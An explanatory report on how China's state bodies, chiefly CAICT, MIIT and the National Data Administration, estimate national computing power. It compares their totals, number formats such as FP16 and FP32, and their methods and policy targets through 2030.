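# CAICT's Computing Power Reports and China's Official Compute Totals

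## The reports, the agencies behind them and the unit they use

Chinese officials and state researchers use the term computing power (算力) for the capacity of machines to process data. It covers the ordinary servers behind websites and banks, the specialised servers that train and run AI models, and supercomputers. Several state bodies publish totals for China's computing power, and one body's total can be several times another's for the same year, because they count different machines and do not all use the same unit.

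Many of the figures in circulation come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a Beijing research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms, electronics and manufacturing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) into English, calls CAICT a "state-run think tank". CAICT also estimates the size of China's digital economy. Its *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) gives a figure of 59.2 trillion yuan for 2024, or 43.8% of GDP.

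### The series and its editions

The 2021 white paper was the first in a series. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) followed in November 2022, and its *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023) in September 2023. The fourth edition, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), is called a "blue book", and its title also covers advanced computing. The change from "white paper" to "blue book" means little, because CAICT renamed a whole collection of its white papers this way and promised to keep the same approach.

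The table lists the four editions and the national total in each, measured in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS). One exaFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second.

| Published | Year of the data | CAICT's total for China (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 2020 | 135 |
| November 2022 | 2021 | 202 |
| September 2023 | 2022 | 302 |
| January 2025 | 2023 | 435 |

The year in a report's title doesn't reliably match the year of its data. The blue book has 2024 in its title but came out in January 2025 and describes 2023. It appears to be the latest edition, so a total quoted from it in late 2026 is probably three years old.

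The main product of the series is a score for each province, the "computing power development index". In the first edition, CAICT scored provinces on the scale of their computing power, the environment for it (networks and investment) and how much their consumers and industries use it. By 2023 it had added scores for the computing industry and for technology, with weights derived from expert opinion. The national totals that newspapers quote come from the chapters before the ranking.

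CAICT also publishes a series with a confusingly similar name, the *Comprehensive Computing Power Index* (中国综合算力指数). According to CAICT's 2023 white paper, the comprehensive index rates infrastructure (computing, storage, network capacity and environment), while the development index also covers industry, technology and applications.

### Whose figures they are

CAICT labels its totals as its own work. In the blue book, it introduces the figure of 435 EFLOPS with 经中国信通院测算, "by CAICT's estimate", and at the end of the preface it acknowledges shortcomings and asks for criticism. People still tend to read the numbers as official because CAICT belongs to the ministry that makes policy on computing power, and CAICT prints the ministry's figures on the same page as its own.

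It is also sometimes hard to tell CAICT's data from MIIT's. In the main text of the 2023 white paper, CAICT credits MIIT with a figure of 180 EFLOPS for the capacity of China's data centres and similar sites, but the appendix on method bases the capacity of such sites on CAICT's own statistics. Both can be true if CAICT gathers numbers that MIIT then publishes, but the white paper does not show how much of the "MIIT data" came from CAICT.

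CAICT does not treat the government's counts as settled fact either. Its *算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report on the economics of computing power, says that traditional government counting methods struggle to keep up with growth and that the government has long lacked a clear picture of how much capacity exists.

### The other publishers of totals

MIIT publishes a total for the capacity installed in computing facilities. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports that this total was 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS for AI.

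The National Data Administration (NDA), which the government created in 2023 to run data policy, reports on computing power each year as part of a wider survey of digital development. Its *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) also gives a total of 280 EFLOPS for 2024. For the end of 2025, the NDA reported 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) of AI capacity alone, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council.

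The third regular source is a commercial assessment of AI computing in China, published jointly by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. Inspur has an interest in the subject, since by CAICT's ranking it led the Chinese market in 2023 for both general and AI servers. IDC's *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025) puts China's AI computing power at 416.7 EFLOPS for 2023 and 725.3 for 2024, and forecasts 1,037.3 for 2025. CAICT's figure for AI computing power in 2023 is 289.4.

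Writers mix these sources freely. An August 2025 article in the trade newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development*, sets an MIIT figure of 748 EFLOPS beside IDC's forecast of 1,037.3. MIIT counted installed capacity, while IDC bases its series on its own tracking of server sales, so the gap does not simply reflect a few months' growth.

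### FLOPS, peak rates and number formats

FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is 10^12 of these operations per second, a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 10^15, and an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18, or 1,000 PFLOPS. CAICT wrote in 2021 that 1 EFLOPS was roughly the computing power of 250,000 mainstream two-processor servers, or two million notebook computers.

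CAICT and IDC add up peak rates, which are the most the hardware could do in theory. A machine's peak rate can be calculated from its design without running it. For example, the Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, has 6,912 cores for standard arithmetic. Each core can do two operations per clock cycle, one multiplication and one addition, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the number of cores by the operations per cycle and the clock rate gives 19.5 trillion operations per second, or 19.5 TFLOPS. Real programs always run below the peak rate because chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

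The A100's peak rate depends on the format in which it stores numbers. Each number takes up 64 bits in FP64, 32 in FP32 and 16 in FP16. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also less work per calculation and less data to move. CAICT associates FP64 with scientific computing, FP32 with graphics and multimedia, and FP16 with deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

The A100's figure of 19.5 TFLOPS is for standard FP32. For AI work the chip also has tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which give it a peak of 312 TFLOPS in FP16, sixteen times as much. It takes about 3,200 A100s to reach 1 EFLOPS in FP16 and about 51,000 to reach it in standard FP32. A total without a stated format is therefore ambiguous, and for AI chips the difference between formats can be larger than several years of growth.

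Two official figures from early 2025 seem inconsistent because they use different numerical precisions. The National Data Administration gives China's total computing power for 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, which it labels as FP32. According to CAICT's report on the economics of computing power, China had 748 EFLOPS of AI capacity three months later, measured in FP16. Without the labels, AI capacity would seem to be more than twice the country's total computing power.

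Different number formats also explain some of the gap between IDC's and CAICT's figures. IDC measures AI servers in FP16 and ordinary servers in FP64, while CAICT converts everything to FP32. For ordinary servers in 2023, IDC gives 59.3 EFLOPS and CAICT gives 140.4. Server processors can typically do about twice as many operations in FP32 as in FP64, so IDC's figure would be about 119 EFLOPS in CAICT's format. That accounts for most of the gap. The rest must come from something else, such as the number of servers each organization counts or the computing power it assigns to each.

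### What counts as computing power

CAICT sorts machines into three categories:

- Basic computing power (基础算力) comes from ordinary servers built on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software.
- Intelligent computing power (智能算力) comes from servers with GPUs or other accelerator chips, which train AI models and run them for users.
- Supercomputing power (超算算力) comes from supercomputers and similar clusters, mostly for science and engineering.

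CAICT and the ministries use "intelligent" as the official word for AI capacity. The term refers to the type of hardware, regardless of how the owner uses it. This category has grown fastest and made up two thirds of CAICT's total for 2023, while supercomputers made up about 1%.

CAICT first measures each category in the format that suits it: FP32 for basic computing, FP16 for intelligent computing and FP64 for supercomputing. It then converts the FP16 and FP64 figures to FP32 so that it can add all three together. The conversion from FP16 is important because most of the total comes from figures measured in that format.

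CAICT counts only what it calls more intensive and larger-scale forms of computing power. It excludes personal computers, phones and other terminals, and edge devices (small computers placed near where data is produced, for example in factories). By CAICT's 2021 rule of thumb, every 100 million notebooks would add 50 EFLOPS, more than a third of its total for 2020. The consultancy Roland Berger and Huawei have published a wider count that includes edge devices and terminals. CAICT's narrower count is more useful to anyone interested in AI or cloud services, because a hundred million laptops cannot be pooled to train a model.

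The estimates for China also exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so they cover only the mainland. CAICT gives the availability and continuity of data as the reason.

### Equipment totals and facility totals

Since the 2022 edition CAICT has printed two national totals side by side, one for "computing equipment" and one for "infrastructure".

CAICT estimates the equipment total itself from sales, so it does not need to know where the servers went. It takes the servers shipped in China over the past six years, assigns each one an average peak rate for the year it shipped, and adds the supercomputers.

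The facility total is the government's figure for the capacity installed in data centres, intelligent computing centres and supercomputing centres. An intelligent computing centre is a site built for AI work, and CAICT counts only those with at least 500 AI accelerator cards.

For 2023 the equipment total was 435 EFLOPS and the facility total 230 EFLOPS, both in FP32. The two totals are probably based on different amounts of computing power per server. The equipment total covers 21.9 million general servers and 1.14 million AI servers, while CAICT quotes an NDA figure of more than 25 million servers in use in data centres alone. The facilities therefore seem to hold more machines than the equipment total covers, but with about half the computing power. Part of the gap may also come from servers in offices, factories and small server rooms, which the facility count misses.

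## How CAICT estimates national totals and country shares

CAICT calculates the server part of its equipment total with one formula, which it applies separately to general servers and AI servers:

*capacity = the sum, over the last six years, of (servers shipped in the year × average capacity of a server shipped that year)*

CAICT uses the same method for the whole world, and a country's share is its own total divided by the world's.

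The shipment numbers come mostly from market research firms. CAICT's 2025 blue book lists IDC, Gartner, Counterpoint, TrendForce and Mercury Research, along with the chip industry's trade statistics. For supercomputers, CAICT uses the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, and the HPC TOP100, a Chinese ranking, and supplements both with data from manufacturers.

For general servers, CAICT also gives a formula for the capacity of one machine:

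*peak rate = processors × cores per processor × clock rate × FP32 operations per core per clock cycle*

For example, a server might have two Intel Xeon Gold 6248 processors, a model from 2019. Each processor has 20 cores, a base clock of 2.5 billion cycles per second and up to 64 FP32 operations per core per cycle. Multiplying 2 × 20 × 2.5 billion × 64 gives 6.4 trillion operations per second, or 6.4 TFLOPS.

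CAICT publishes no such formula for AI servers. It also doesn't publish the yearly averages for either kind of server, so outsiders cannot recalculate its totals. They can only divide the totals by the number of servers and check whether the average per server is plausible for real hardware.

### The 2023 total, worked through

These are CAICT's components for 2023, all in FP32.

| Category | China (EFLOPS) | World (EFLOPS) | China's share | US share |
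|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 140.4 | 497 | 28% | 36% |
| Intelligent | 289.4 | 875 | 33% | 43% |
| Supercomputing | 5.1 | 25 | 20% | 54% |
| Total | 435 | 1,397 | 31% | 41% |

The basic total covers 21.9 million general servers and averages 6.4 TFLOPS per server, the same as the Xeon server above. That is plausible, though perhaps a little high for all servers sold from 2018 to 2023. A cheaper 2019 server with two 10-core Xeon Silver 4210 processors peaks at about 1.4 TFLOPS, while one with two 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processors reaches 9.2. Intel's processors also run at a lower clock rate when they use the instructions that allow 64 operations per cycle, and CAICT doesn't say which clock rate it uses. The same calculation gives averages of 4.8 TFLOPS for 2021 and 5.7 for 2022, a reasonable rise as newer machines replace old ones.

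The intelligent total covers 1.14 million AI servers, an average of about 254 TFLOPS each. Whether that is realistic depends on how CAICT converts FP16 to FP32, which it has never explained. It could use any of several ratios. The tensor cores in Nvidia's A100 run twice as fast in FP16 as in TF32, a format Nvidia offers as a substitute for FP32. Their FP16 rate is 16 times that of the chip's ordinary FP32 cores. For the older V100, the ratio of FP16 to ordinary FP32 is about 8. The table shows what each conversion would mean for the average AI server in China.

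| Conversion from FP16 to FP32 | FP16 rate implied by 254 TFLOPS | Equivalent in A100 chips per server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 254 TFLOPS | 0.8 |
| Divide by 2 | 508 TFLOPS | 1.6 |
| Divide by 8 | 2,032 TFLOPS | 6.5 |
| Divide by 16 | 4,064 TFLOPS | 13 |

AI servers usually hold at most eight accelerators, so dividing by 16 can't be right. Dividing by 8 is hard to reconcile with prices. By CAICT's figures, Chinese buyers spent $9.4 billion on 330,000 AI servers in 2023, or about $28,500 each, while Nvidia's eight-A100 system launched at $199,000. The average server must have had one or two powerful chips, or several weak ones. For example, four of Nvidia's small T4 chips together provide 260 TFLOPS in FP16.

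Dividing by 2 therefore looks most likely. A further hint is that the 2021 edition describes a Chinese AI chip, Enflame's Yunsui T20, as having 160 TFLOPS of "single-precision tensor computing power", so CAICT was evidently willing to treat a tensor rate as an FP32 rate.

If CAICT does halve the figures, its 289.4 EFLOPS would be about 580 in FP16, almost 40% above IDC's FP16 estimate of 416.7 for the same year. The two organizations would then disagree about the same machines, but the difference in number formats would make this hard to see.

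The supercomputing figure is the weakest of the three, but it hardly affects the total. In the 2021 edition, CAICT says it relies mainly on LINPACK, a benchmark that measures what a machine achieves on a standard problem, so this component is measured performance while the others are theoretical peaks. The rankings also miss machines whose owners don't enter them, such as a new Sunway supercomputer that never appeared in the TOP500. In the 2022 edition, CAICT credits a simulation on that machine with a sustained 4.4 EFLOPS, yet puts all of China's supercomputers together at 3 EFLOPS. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 4.4 EFLOPS refers to a mix of low-precision formats.

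### World totals and shares, 2020 to 2023

The four editions give the following series.

| Year of the data | World (EFLOPS) | China (EFLOPS) | Overall share: China | Overall share: US | Intelligent share: China | Intelligent share: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 429 | 135 | 31% | 36% | 52% | 19% |
| 2021 | 615 | 202 | 33% | 34% | 45% | 28% |
| 2022 | 906 | 302 | 33% | 34% | 39% | 31% |
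| 2023 | 1,397 | 435 | 31% | 41% | 33% | 43% |

In 2021 and 2022 China and the United States were almost level overall, because China's lead in AI servers made up for its smaller stock of general servers. A year later the United States was ten percentage points ahead. Its share of basic computing power had risen only from 35% to 36%, so almost all of the change came from AI computing power.

In the blue book, CAICT forecasts that China's computing power will grow by 45% a year for three years, which would take the total from 435 to about 1,330 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. It expects intelligent computing power to pass 1,000 EFLOPS that year.

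### Why the United States overtook China in AI capacity

CAICT doesn't publish a US total in EFLOPS, but multiplying the US share by the world total gives an estimate. By that calculation, US intelligent computing power grew by about 170%, from about 140 EFLOPS in 2022 to about 376 in 2023, while China's grew by 62%, from 178.5 to 289.4. The United States accounted for roughly 56% of the intelligent computing power added worldwide in 2023, and China for 26%.

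The obvious cause is the rush to buy AI servers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American cloud companies were the largest buyers. According to IDC figures that CAICT quotes, worldwide sales of AI servers rose by 157% in 2023, to $47 billion. In China, sales of servers with accelerators rose by 104%. The number of machines sold grew more slowly, by 34.5% worldwide and 15% in China.

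US export controls probably also played a part. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but the same peak rate in FP16. Slower links make it harder to train large models on many chips at once, but they don't affect a total based on peak rates. The controls could therefore lower China's 2023 figure only by reducing the number of chips that Chinese companies bought. In October 2023 the US government also restricted the A800 and H800.

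Some of the shift might come from a change in CAICT's data sources. CAICT took its figure for worldwide AI server shipments in 2023 (1.18 million) from TrendForce, which was not among the data suppliers it listed a year earlier. If CAICT changed its source for world shipments between editions, the shares for 2022 and 2023 are not fully comparable.

The American lead could also be larger than CAICT estimates. Dividing the AI capacity added in 2023 by the servers shipped that year, and ignoring the few old machines that dropped out of the count, gives about 336 TFLOPS per server in China and 368 elsewhere, a difference of only 10%. Yet by the figures CAICT quotes, buyers outside China paid around $44,000 per server, 55% more than Chinese buyers. Expensive AI servers tend to hold more powerful chips, so CAICT may be using averages for China and the rest of the world that are too similar. This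 comparison is rough because it mixes data from IDC and TrendForce, and price is an imperfect guide to performance.

### The change from chips to servers

China's share of intelligent computing power fell from 52% in the 2020 data to 39% in the 2022 data, but a change of method may explain part of the fall. In the 2021 edition, CAICT multiplied shipments of accelerator chips by the average capacity of a chip. Since the 2022 edition, it has counted AI servers instead.

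The two methods can give different answers because some accelerators go into workstations and other equipment instead of AI servers and, more importantly, because China builds servers for export. Inspur alone had about a fifth of the world market for AI servers in 2021, according to CAICT. If the chip data recorded deliveries to server factories, China's total would have included machines that ended up abroad. That could explain some of the 52%, though CAICT has not said why it changed the method or how much difference the change made.

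CAICT nevertheless reported that China's intelligent computing power grew by 85% in 2021, from 56 EFLOPS to 104. It had calculated the first total from chips and the second from servers, so the 85% mixes real growth with the effect of the new method.

The decline since then is better supported because the unit was AI servers throughout. China's share fell from 45% to 39% to 33%, while the American share rose from 28% to 31% to 43%. China was already losing about six points a year before the American share jumped in 2023.

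### Lifetimes, averages and locations

CAICT uses a six-year window because, according to its 2021 edition, servers generally have a service life of six years under asset allocation standards. A server therefore counts in full for six years, whether or not anyone is using it, and is then excluded. Many servers evidently last longer, since data centres alone hold more servers than the six-year count covers.

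The choice of a six-year window affects the total for general servers more than the total for AI servers. Nearly half of the general servers in the 2023 total date from 2018 to 2020, so a three-year window would remove a large part of that total. Only about a quarter of the AI servers are that old, and they are slower than the recent ones, so a three-year window would lower the AI total by a quarter at most.

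A single average for each year is riskier for AI servers than for general ones because AI servers vary so much in performance. A server with four T4 chips has a peak of 260 TFLOPS in FP16, and one with eight H100s has about 7,900. If a year's shipments consisted only of these two types, the average would be about 640 TFLOPS with 5% H100 servers and about 1,030 with 10%. Estimating 10% when the true share was 5% would therefore overstate the year's total by about 60%. CAICT doesn't say whether it weights its averages by the models actually sold or picks a typical machine.

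The provincial data in the 2023 white paper suggest that sales records often count servers where the buyer is based rather than where they run. Beijing tops CAICT's list of the largest server markets in 2022, and neighbouring Hebei is not in the top five. But Hebei ranks fourth and Beijing fifth by capacity installed in data centres. Companies based in Beijing seem to buy servers and run them in Hebei, where land is cheaper.

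The same problem could affect the country shares. American cloud companies run large data centres in Europe and Asia, and CAICT doesn't say whether it counts their servers there as American. Amazon has a data centre in Zhongwei, in China's Ningxia region, as CAICT mentions in the blue book. The 43% share for the United States could mean machines in the United States or machines that American companies bought. Anyone using it to judge how much computing power American AI companies can use would need to know which. China's share is ambiguous in a similar way, because Chinese companies also rent and own servers abroad.

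### The provincial index and the GDP claim

The scale of computing power is only one of the five dimensions in the provincial index. In the latest version, CAICT divides the five into 14 indicators, including server capacity, chip output, software revenue, patents, internet bandwidth and IT spending.

The experts score the relative importance of the indicators, and CAICT converts the scores into weights using the analytic hierarchy process, a standard procedure. It standardizes each province's data and adds up the weighted results. It doesn't publish the weights. Guangdong ranked first for 2023, followed by Beijing, Zhejiang, Jiangsu, Shanghai and Shandong.

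CAICT then compares the index with the size of each province's economy and finds that the two rise together. It says each additional point on the index adds roughly 122 billion yuan to GDP. The figure was 129.3 billion in the first edition, 148.5 billion in the second and 128.5 billion in the third. CAICT attributes the latest fall to a weak world economy, diminishing returns, slow commercial use of large AI models and a delay of one to three years before new capacity has its full effect.

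A simpler possible explanation is that the blue book uses a revised index. CAICT dropped data-centre capacity and mobile internet traffic from the index and added a count of model projects selected by the industry ministry. A point on the new index isn't equivalent to a point on the old one, so the yuan value of a point could change even with no change in the economy.

The correlation with GDP is unsurprising because most of the indicators are absolute amounts, not adjusted for population, so big provinces score well because of their size. One indicator also includes part of GDP, which is bound to produce a correlation. CAICT measures "industrial digitalization" by the value that digital technology adds in other industries. In Guangdong this came to 4.8 trillion yuan in 2023, more than a third of the province's GDP.

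Higher economic output could also lead to more computing power, since rich provinces have more companies that can afford servers. CAICT also states that each yuan invested in computing power leads to 3 to 4 yuan of output. In the 2021 edition, it derived this figure from input-output tables, which trace what industries buy from one another but can't show what the same money would have produced if companies had spent it on something else.

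CAICT repeated the causal claim in its 2025 report on the economics of computing power, writing that growth in the sector, together with policy support, has strongly promoted GDP growth. A comparison of provinces in a single year cannot establish causation. A better test would be whether provinces that added capacity quickly later grew faster than otherwise similar provinces that did not.

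## The government's count of installed capacity and its use in policy

The government's facility total covers only servers installed at known sites. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which MIIT issued with five other bodies, defines computing power as the ability of data-centre servers to process data.

The table lists the totals from MIIT and the NDA, along with one that the National Institute of Data Development, a state research institute, published in August 2026.

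| Date | Publisher | Scope | EFLOPS | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | MIIT, via CAICT | All computing | 140 | Probably FP32 |
| End of 2022 | MIIT, via CAICT | All computing | 180 | Probably FP32 |
| End of 2023 | MIIT, via CAICT | All computing | 230 | FP32 |
| End of 2024 | MIIT and NDA | All computing | 280, of which 90 AI | FP32 |
| March 2025 | MIIT | AI only | 748 | FP16 |
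| June 2025 | MIIT | AI only | 788 | FP16, by inference |
| End of 2025 | NDA and MIIT | AI only | 1,590 | FP16 |
| March 2026 | MIIT | AI only | 1,882 | FP16 |
| June 2026 | MIIT | AI only | 2,185 | FP16, by inference |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | AI only | 2,400 | Probably FP16 |
| July 2026 | NDA | AI only | 2,450 | FP16 |

The table contains two series. The older one covers all computing, measured in FP32, and the newer one covers only AI capacity, measured in FP16. A growth rate calculated between the two, for example from 280 to 1,590, is meaningless.

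### The jump from 90 to 748 EFLOPS

The official figure for AI capacity rose more than eightfold between the end of 2024 and March 2025, from 90 to 748 EFLOPS. New hardware can't explain the rise, because IDC estimates that China added about 309 EFLOPS of AI capacity in all of 2024, less than half the official increase for that single quarter.

The 90 and 748 EFLOPS figures differ because the first is in FP32 and the second is in FP16. The later figures continue the FP16 series. 环球网, a news site, labels the March 2026 figure of 1,882 EFLOPS as FP16, and China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the June 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS was up 177% on the year, which is correct only if the June 2025 figure was 788 EFLOPS. MIIT does not appear to have announced the change or restated its older figures in FP16.

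The size of the jump also fits. The total rose from 90 to 748, a factor of 8.3, and some of that must be real growth during the quarter. The V100's FP16 rate is about 8 times its ordinary FP32 rate, so MIIT seems to have used something close to the chips' ordinary FP32 rates before the switch, whereas CAICT probably halves the FP16 rate.

This difference could explain most of the gap between the two totals for 2023. If CAICT's 289 EFLOPS of AI capacity is about 580 EFLOPS in FP16, dividing by 8 instead of 2 would give about 72. The equipment total would then fall from 435 EFLOPS to about 220, close to the facility total of 230.

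MIIT may have started counting more sites at about the same time. It measures the size of data centres in standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. An MIIT official said at a briefing in April 2025 that over 9 million were in use, according to the chip news site Laoyaoba (2025). By August, People's Posts and Telecommunications News was reporting 10.43 million, 18.5% more than in 2024. But an increase of that size could explain only a small part of an eightfold jump.

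The same newspaper article seems to mix up the two formats. It describes the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the country's total computing power, which would put the total at about 2,140 EFLOPS. That would leave about 1,390 EFLOPS for ordinary servers and supercomputers, compared with 190 at the end of 2024. The 35% was probably calculated in FP32, since AI made up 32% of the FP32 total at the end of 2024 and the government's target for 2025 was 35%. A government website carries the article in English without a correction.

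It is also unclear how the article's figure for the eight national computing hubs relates to the national totals. The hubs are the regions where the government concentrates data centres under a programme called "East Data, West Computing". According to the NDA, they had 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. That is almost twice the national FP32 figure from a few months earlier but less than a quarter of the FP16 figure. By mid-2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), the hubs had nearly 90% of the country's AI capacity. Their share is very unlikely to have risen from a quarter to nearly 90% in fifteen months. The NDA may have used another number format in 2025, or counted only selected data-centre clusters within the hub regions.

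### Whether MIIT and the NDA count the same facilities

Until the end of 2025, the MIIT and NDA figures matched closely. Both agencies gave 280 EFLOPS for 2024. In August 2025 an MIIT vice minister, Xiong Jijun, gave AI capacity as 788 EFLOPS, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Five days later the head of the NDA, Liu Liehong, gave it as 780,000 PFLOPS, or 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). For the end of 2025, MIIT's latest five-year plan gives 1,590 EFLOPS, the same as the NDA.

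Two totals for the end of June 2026 differ. MIIT's total was 2,185 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The National Institute of Data Development's was 2,400 EFLOPS, up 50.9% in six months, according to 金融界's *我国智算规模达240万PFLOPS，半年增长50.9%* (2026). That growth rate implies a total of about 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which matches MIIT's figure for that date. MIIT's June total implies growth of 37% over the same period.

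The NDA's next figure is closer to the institute's. The Xinhua report *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高亢 and 向定杰, 2026) quotes an NDA official who put China's intelligent computing capacity at 2.45 million PFLOPS in FP16 at the end of July. This is 2% above the institute's June figure and 12% above MIIT's.

The agencies' totals probably differ because they now count different sites. They run separate monitoring systems, and neither appears to have published a list of the facilities it counts or a method as detailed as CAICT's. Number format is unlikely to be the cause, because switching formats would change a total by at least a factor of two.

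### How the agencies collect their data

The NDA's system is a national platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power. According to the newspaper Global Times (2026), which covered the NDA's report on 2025, the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7% of the country's AI capacity. By the end of July 2026 it monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS of AI capacity, or 59% of the NDA's total, according to the Xinhua report. The figure for the remaining million PFLOPS must come from another source, perhaps reports from companies or local governments.

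MIIT's system is called the China Computing Platform (中国算力平台). The 2023 action plan called for better data collection through it, and by August 2025 MIIT had connected ten provincial platforms: Shanxi, Liaoning, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Henan, Qinghai, Ningxia and Xinjiang. Beijing, Hebei, Guangdong, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were not among them, although all five are part of the national hubs.

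In September 2026 MIIT announced that it had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", as China Daily put it. But MIIT's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the five-year plan for the telecoms and internet sector published the same month, still lists connecting the whole platform and extending automated monitoring as tasks for the period to 2030.

MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) also aims to give computing resources standard identifiers and bring them together on national, regional and industry platforms by the end of 2026. Identifiers could help prevent double counting, for example when a data-centre owner and a cloud company that rents space there both report the same servers. However, the plan concerns "public" computing power, which appears to mean capacity offered to outside customers, so it may not include servers that a company keeps for its own models.

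Automated monitoring is meant to do more than improve statistics, and the five-year plan mentions it together with matching supply to demand. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told the September conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether users can find and use the capacity.

### The doubling in late 2025 and IDC's figures

The FP16 series grew unevenly in 2025. AI capacity rose by 40 EFLOPS between March and June, then by 802 EFLOPS in the next six months, more than doubling. In the first half of 2026, MIIT's figure rose by about 300 EFLOPS a quarter.

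The number of racks also jumped in the second half of 2025, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million, according to NDA figures reported by 环球网. The added racks correspond to 7.2 gigawatts of power capacity. The count had risen from 8.1 million at the end of 2023 to between 9 and 10.4 million in early 2025.

IDC and Inspur's estimate of 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024 is a partial check on MIIT's count. It is 3% below MIIT's figure for March 2025, and both are in FP16. The agreement may be partly luck, since IDC works from server sales. The official total for 2025 was 53% higher than the 1,037.3 EFLOPS that IDC and Inspur had forecast.

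The doubling looks even more surprising when compared with forecast spending. IDC and Inspur expected China's AI computing market to reach $25.9 billion in 2025, as 谷业凯 reported, and AI capacity to grow by 312 EFLOPS, which is roughly $83 million per EFLOPS. At that price, the 802 EFLOPS the government added to its count in half a year would have cost about $67 billion.

Chinese companies may have bought far more than IDC expected, and prices per EFLOPS may have fallen. Wider coverage probably also explains part of the increase, because both agencies were building up their monitoring at the time. If so, the earlier totals were too low, and China's AI capacity grew more slowly than the official totals did.

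IDC and Inspur published another report in September 2026, on infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026), the report argues that agents greatly increase the amount of text models process and therefore the demand for computing power. This is a reason to expect continued growth, but it doesn't show how much capacity existed at the end of 2025.

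### The targets for 2025

The 2023 action plan set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with intelligent computing power making up 35%. It also set interim targets of 220 EFLOPS and 25% for 2023, and 260 EFLOPS and 30% for 2024.

The plan doesn't state a number format, but its glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 mainstream server processors. A Beijing municipal government document on data centres gives the same equivalents and specifies FP32. The supercomputer comparison also suggests FP32, since five Tianhe-2As, each with a peak of about 100 PFLOPS in FP64, would total only half an EFLOPS.

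On this basis, China met its interim targets for total capacity in both years, with 230 EFLOPS in 2023 and 280 in 2024. The AI share in 2024 was 32%, also above the target. The targets were not very demanding. The government published the plan in October 2023, less than three months before the first deadline, and called for growth of 40 EFLOPS a year, the same amount by which capacity had just grown. It also aimed for 50 intelligent computing centres by 2025, but CAICT counted 60 by the end of 2023.

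China almost certainly met the 2025 target, though this is harder to confirm because the agencies had moved to reporting AI capacity in FP16 and do not seem to have published an FP32 total for the end of that year. The country needed only 20 EFLOPS more than it had at the end of 2024, including 15 for AI. If AI capacity in FP32 grew in line with the FP16 figures from March to December, it rose from 90 to at least 190 EFLOPS. Even with no growth in other computing, the total would have been about 380 EFLOPS and the AI share about 50%. Part of the growth may come from wider coverage, but these estimates are well above the target.

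Comparing the 300 EFLOPS target with the new figure of 1,590 EFLOPS would greatly exaggerate the success, since the new figure is more than five times as large. Both series were in public use for a while. In May 2025 the NDA repeated the 300 EFLOPS goal in its action plan, when AI capacity alone was already around 750 EFLOPS in FP16. The Shanghai municipal government's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025) added to the confusion by calling it a target for "supercomputing power".

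### The target for 2030

In the new five-year plan, MIIT sets a target only for AI capacity, which is to rise from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) compares the target with the June 2026 capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS. The target is about 4.5 times the June figure and requires growth of about 40% a year, far below the 177% that MIIT reported for the year to June.

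The starting figure of 1,590 is in FP16, so the target presumably is too, but the plan again doesn't state a format, so MIIT could change it. Many recent AI chips have twice the peak performance in FP8, an 8-bit format, that they have in FP16. If MIIT switched to FP8, China could reach 9,800 EFLOPS with about half the hardware.

MIIT expects cumulative investment in information infrastructure of 3.8 trillion yuan (about $566 billion) from 2026 to 2030, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years. The total includes mobile and fibre networks as well as data centres. At the price implied by IDC's forecast for 2025, the additional 8,210 EFLOPS alone would cost about $680 billion. The target therefore depends on much cheaper AI computing or on spending outside the investment figure. That figure covers telecoms operators and larger internet companies, so it may omit spending by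 some data-centre firms and local governments.

The plan also calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 or more AI chips and for greater efforts to make systems work with Chinese chips. The headline target doesn't distinguish between one large cluster and many small sites, or between Chinese and foreign chips.

### Local totals

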